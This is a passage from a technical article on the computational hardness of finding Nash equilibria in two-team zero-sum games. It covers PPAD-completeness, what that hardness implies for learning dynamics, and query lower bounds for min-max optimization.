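| Two against one (2025) | CLS-complete | Exponentially small | Yes |
| Three against three, both teams playing alike (2025) | PPAD-complete | Inverse polynomial | Only if PPAD is in P |
| Two against two (2026) | PPAD-complete | Inverse polynomial | Only if PPAD is in P |

### What this means for agents that learn

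A learning rule that takes polynomial time per round and always brings four agents to an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, within a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, would put all of PPAD in P. One computer could simulate all four agents and check after each round whether any of them could gain more than ε by switching strategies, which is easy when the payoffs are in a table. This would solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time. If the agents randomised, the result would be a fast randomised algorithm, which most researchers consider just as unlikely.

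The hardness argument applies whatever the agents observe, even if they talk to one another, remember every round or know the whole game. It also covers rules that return each player's average strategy or the strategies from the best round. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, by contrast, limits players who do not know one another's payoffs, however long they have. Hardness limits only what agents can do quickly, so a rule may still converge to an equilibrium eventually, or converge quickly from a good starting point, as KPV-GDA does when its conditions hold.

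The 2025 paper reached an earlier version of this conclusion for symmetric games, and the 2026 result removes the symmetry requirement. In a symmetric game, both sides have the same strategies, and swapping their choices reverses the sign of the payoff. If both sides run the same learning rule from the same starting point, they always play alike, so they can settle only at an equilibrium in which they play alike. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so symmetric learning cannot reach one in polynomial time unless PPAD is in P.

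These conclusions rest on an unproved conjecture. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) avoids it by counting queries instead of computing time. In its setting, an algorithm can learn about f only through queries, each of which returns the value and gradient at a chosen point. The paper proves that for some smooth functions with d variables per side, every algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in some power of d to find a stationary point at inverse polynomial precision. This holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing time between queries, or can also ask for higher derivatives up to any fixed order.

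Their proof adds an extra kind of gate to PureCircuit, whose output follows a rule the algorithm does not know. Each query to f reveals only a modest number of the rule's values, but finding a solution requires exponentially many of those values.

This query bound does not carry over to two-against-two games. With ten actions per player, such a game has 10,000 payoffs, and an algorithm can read them all. In a polymatrix game, the payoff is quadratic, so its gradient is linear apart from a constant, and D + 1 well-chosen gradient queries reveal the whole game, where D is the number of variables. Computing an equilibrium remains hard. The query bound is more relevant to min-max problems with general smooth objectives, such as those in machine learning, where an algorithm may have access only to values and gradients.

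### What hardness does not explain

Anagnostides and colleagues say their result explains why gradient rules fail to converge in two-against-two games, but the connection is looser than this suggests. Kalogiannis and colleagues proved their failure theorem for generalized matching pennies (GMP), whose Nash equilibrium, in which all four players toss fair coins, is easy to find. Play spirals away from it because of the game's eigenvalues, and would do so even if PPAD were in P. Conversely, PPAD-hardness does not imply that play cycles in any particular game, since a rule could converge in every game and still take exponentially long in some of them.

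The hardness result is also weak evidence about games that arise in practice, which may be far easier to solve than the games built in the proof. The proof uses n¹⁶ copies of each node and, already at the cubic stage, a precision finer than n^(−39). For a LinVI problem with ten entries, this is 10¹⁶ copies of each node and a precision finer than 10⁻³⁹. The theorem requires only polynomial bounds, so these large exponents do not weaken it.

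Nash equilibria between two teams, in which all players randomize independently, are harder to compute than team-Nash equilibria (TNE), in which teammates can coordinate through shared secret randomness. A linear program can find a TNE when the payoffs are in a table. With two players per team and ten actions per player, each team has 100 joint actions, so the program solves an ordinary zero-sum game with a 100-by-100 matrix. This advantage disappears for large teams, which have too many joint actions to list.

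The difficulty of two-against-two games remains open at a fixed precision, such as ε = 0.01 with payoffs between 0 and 1. A search over short lists of actions, like that of Hansen and colleagues, takes quasi-polynomial time. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, under a plausible assumption, no algorithm for general two-player games can be much faster than quasi-polynomial. Nobody has extended his proof to team games with a fixed number of players, so a polynomial-time method for a fixed precision may exist. The query bound also does not exclude an algorithm that uses about d^(1/ε) queries, which is polynomial in d when ε is fixed.
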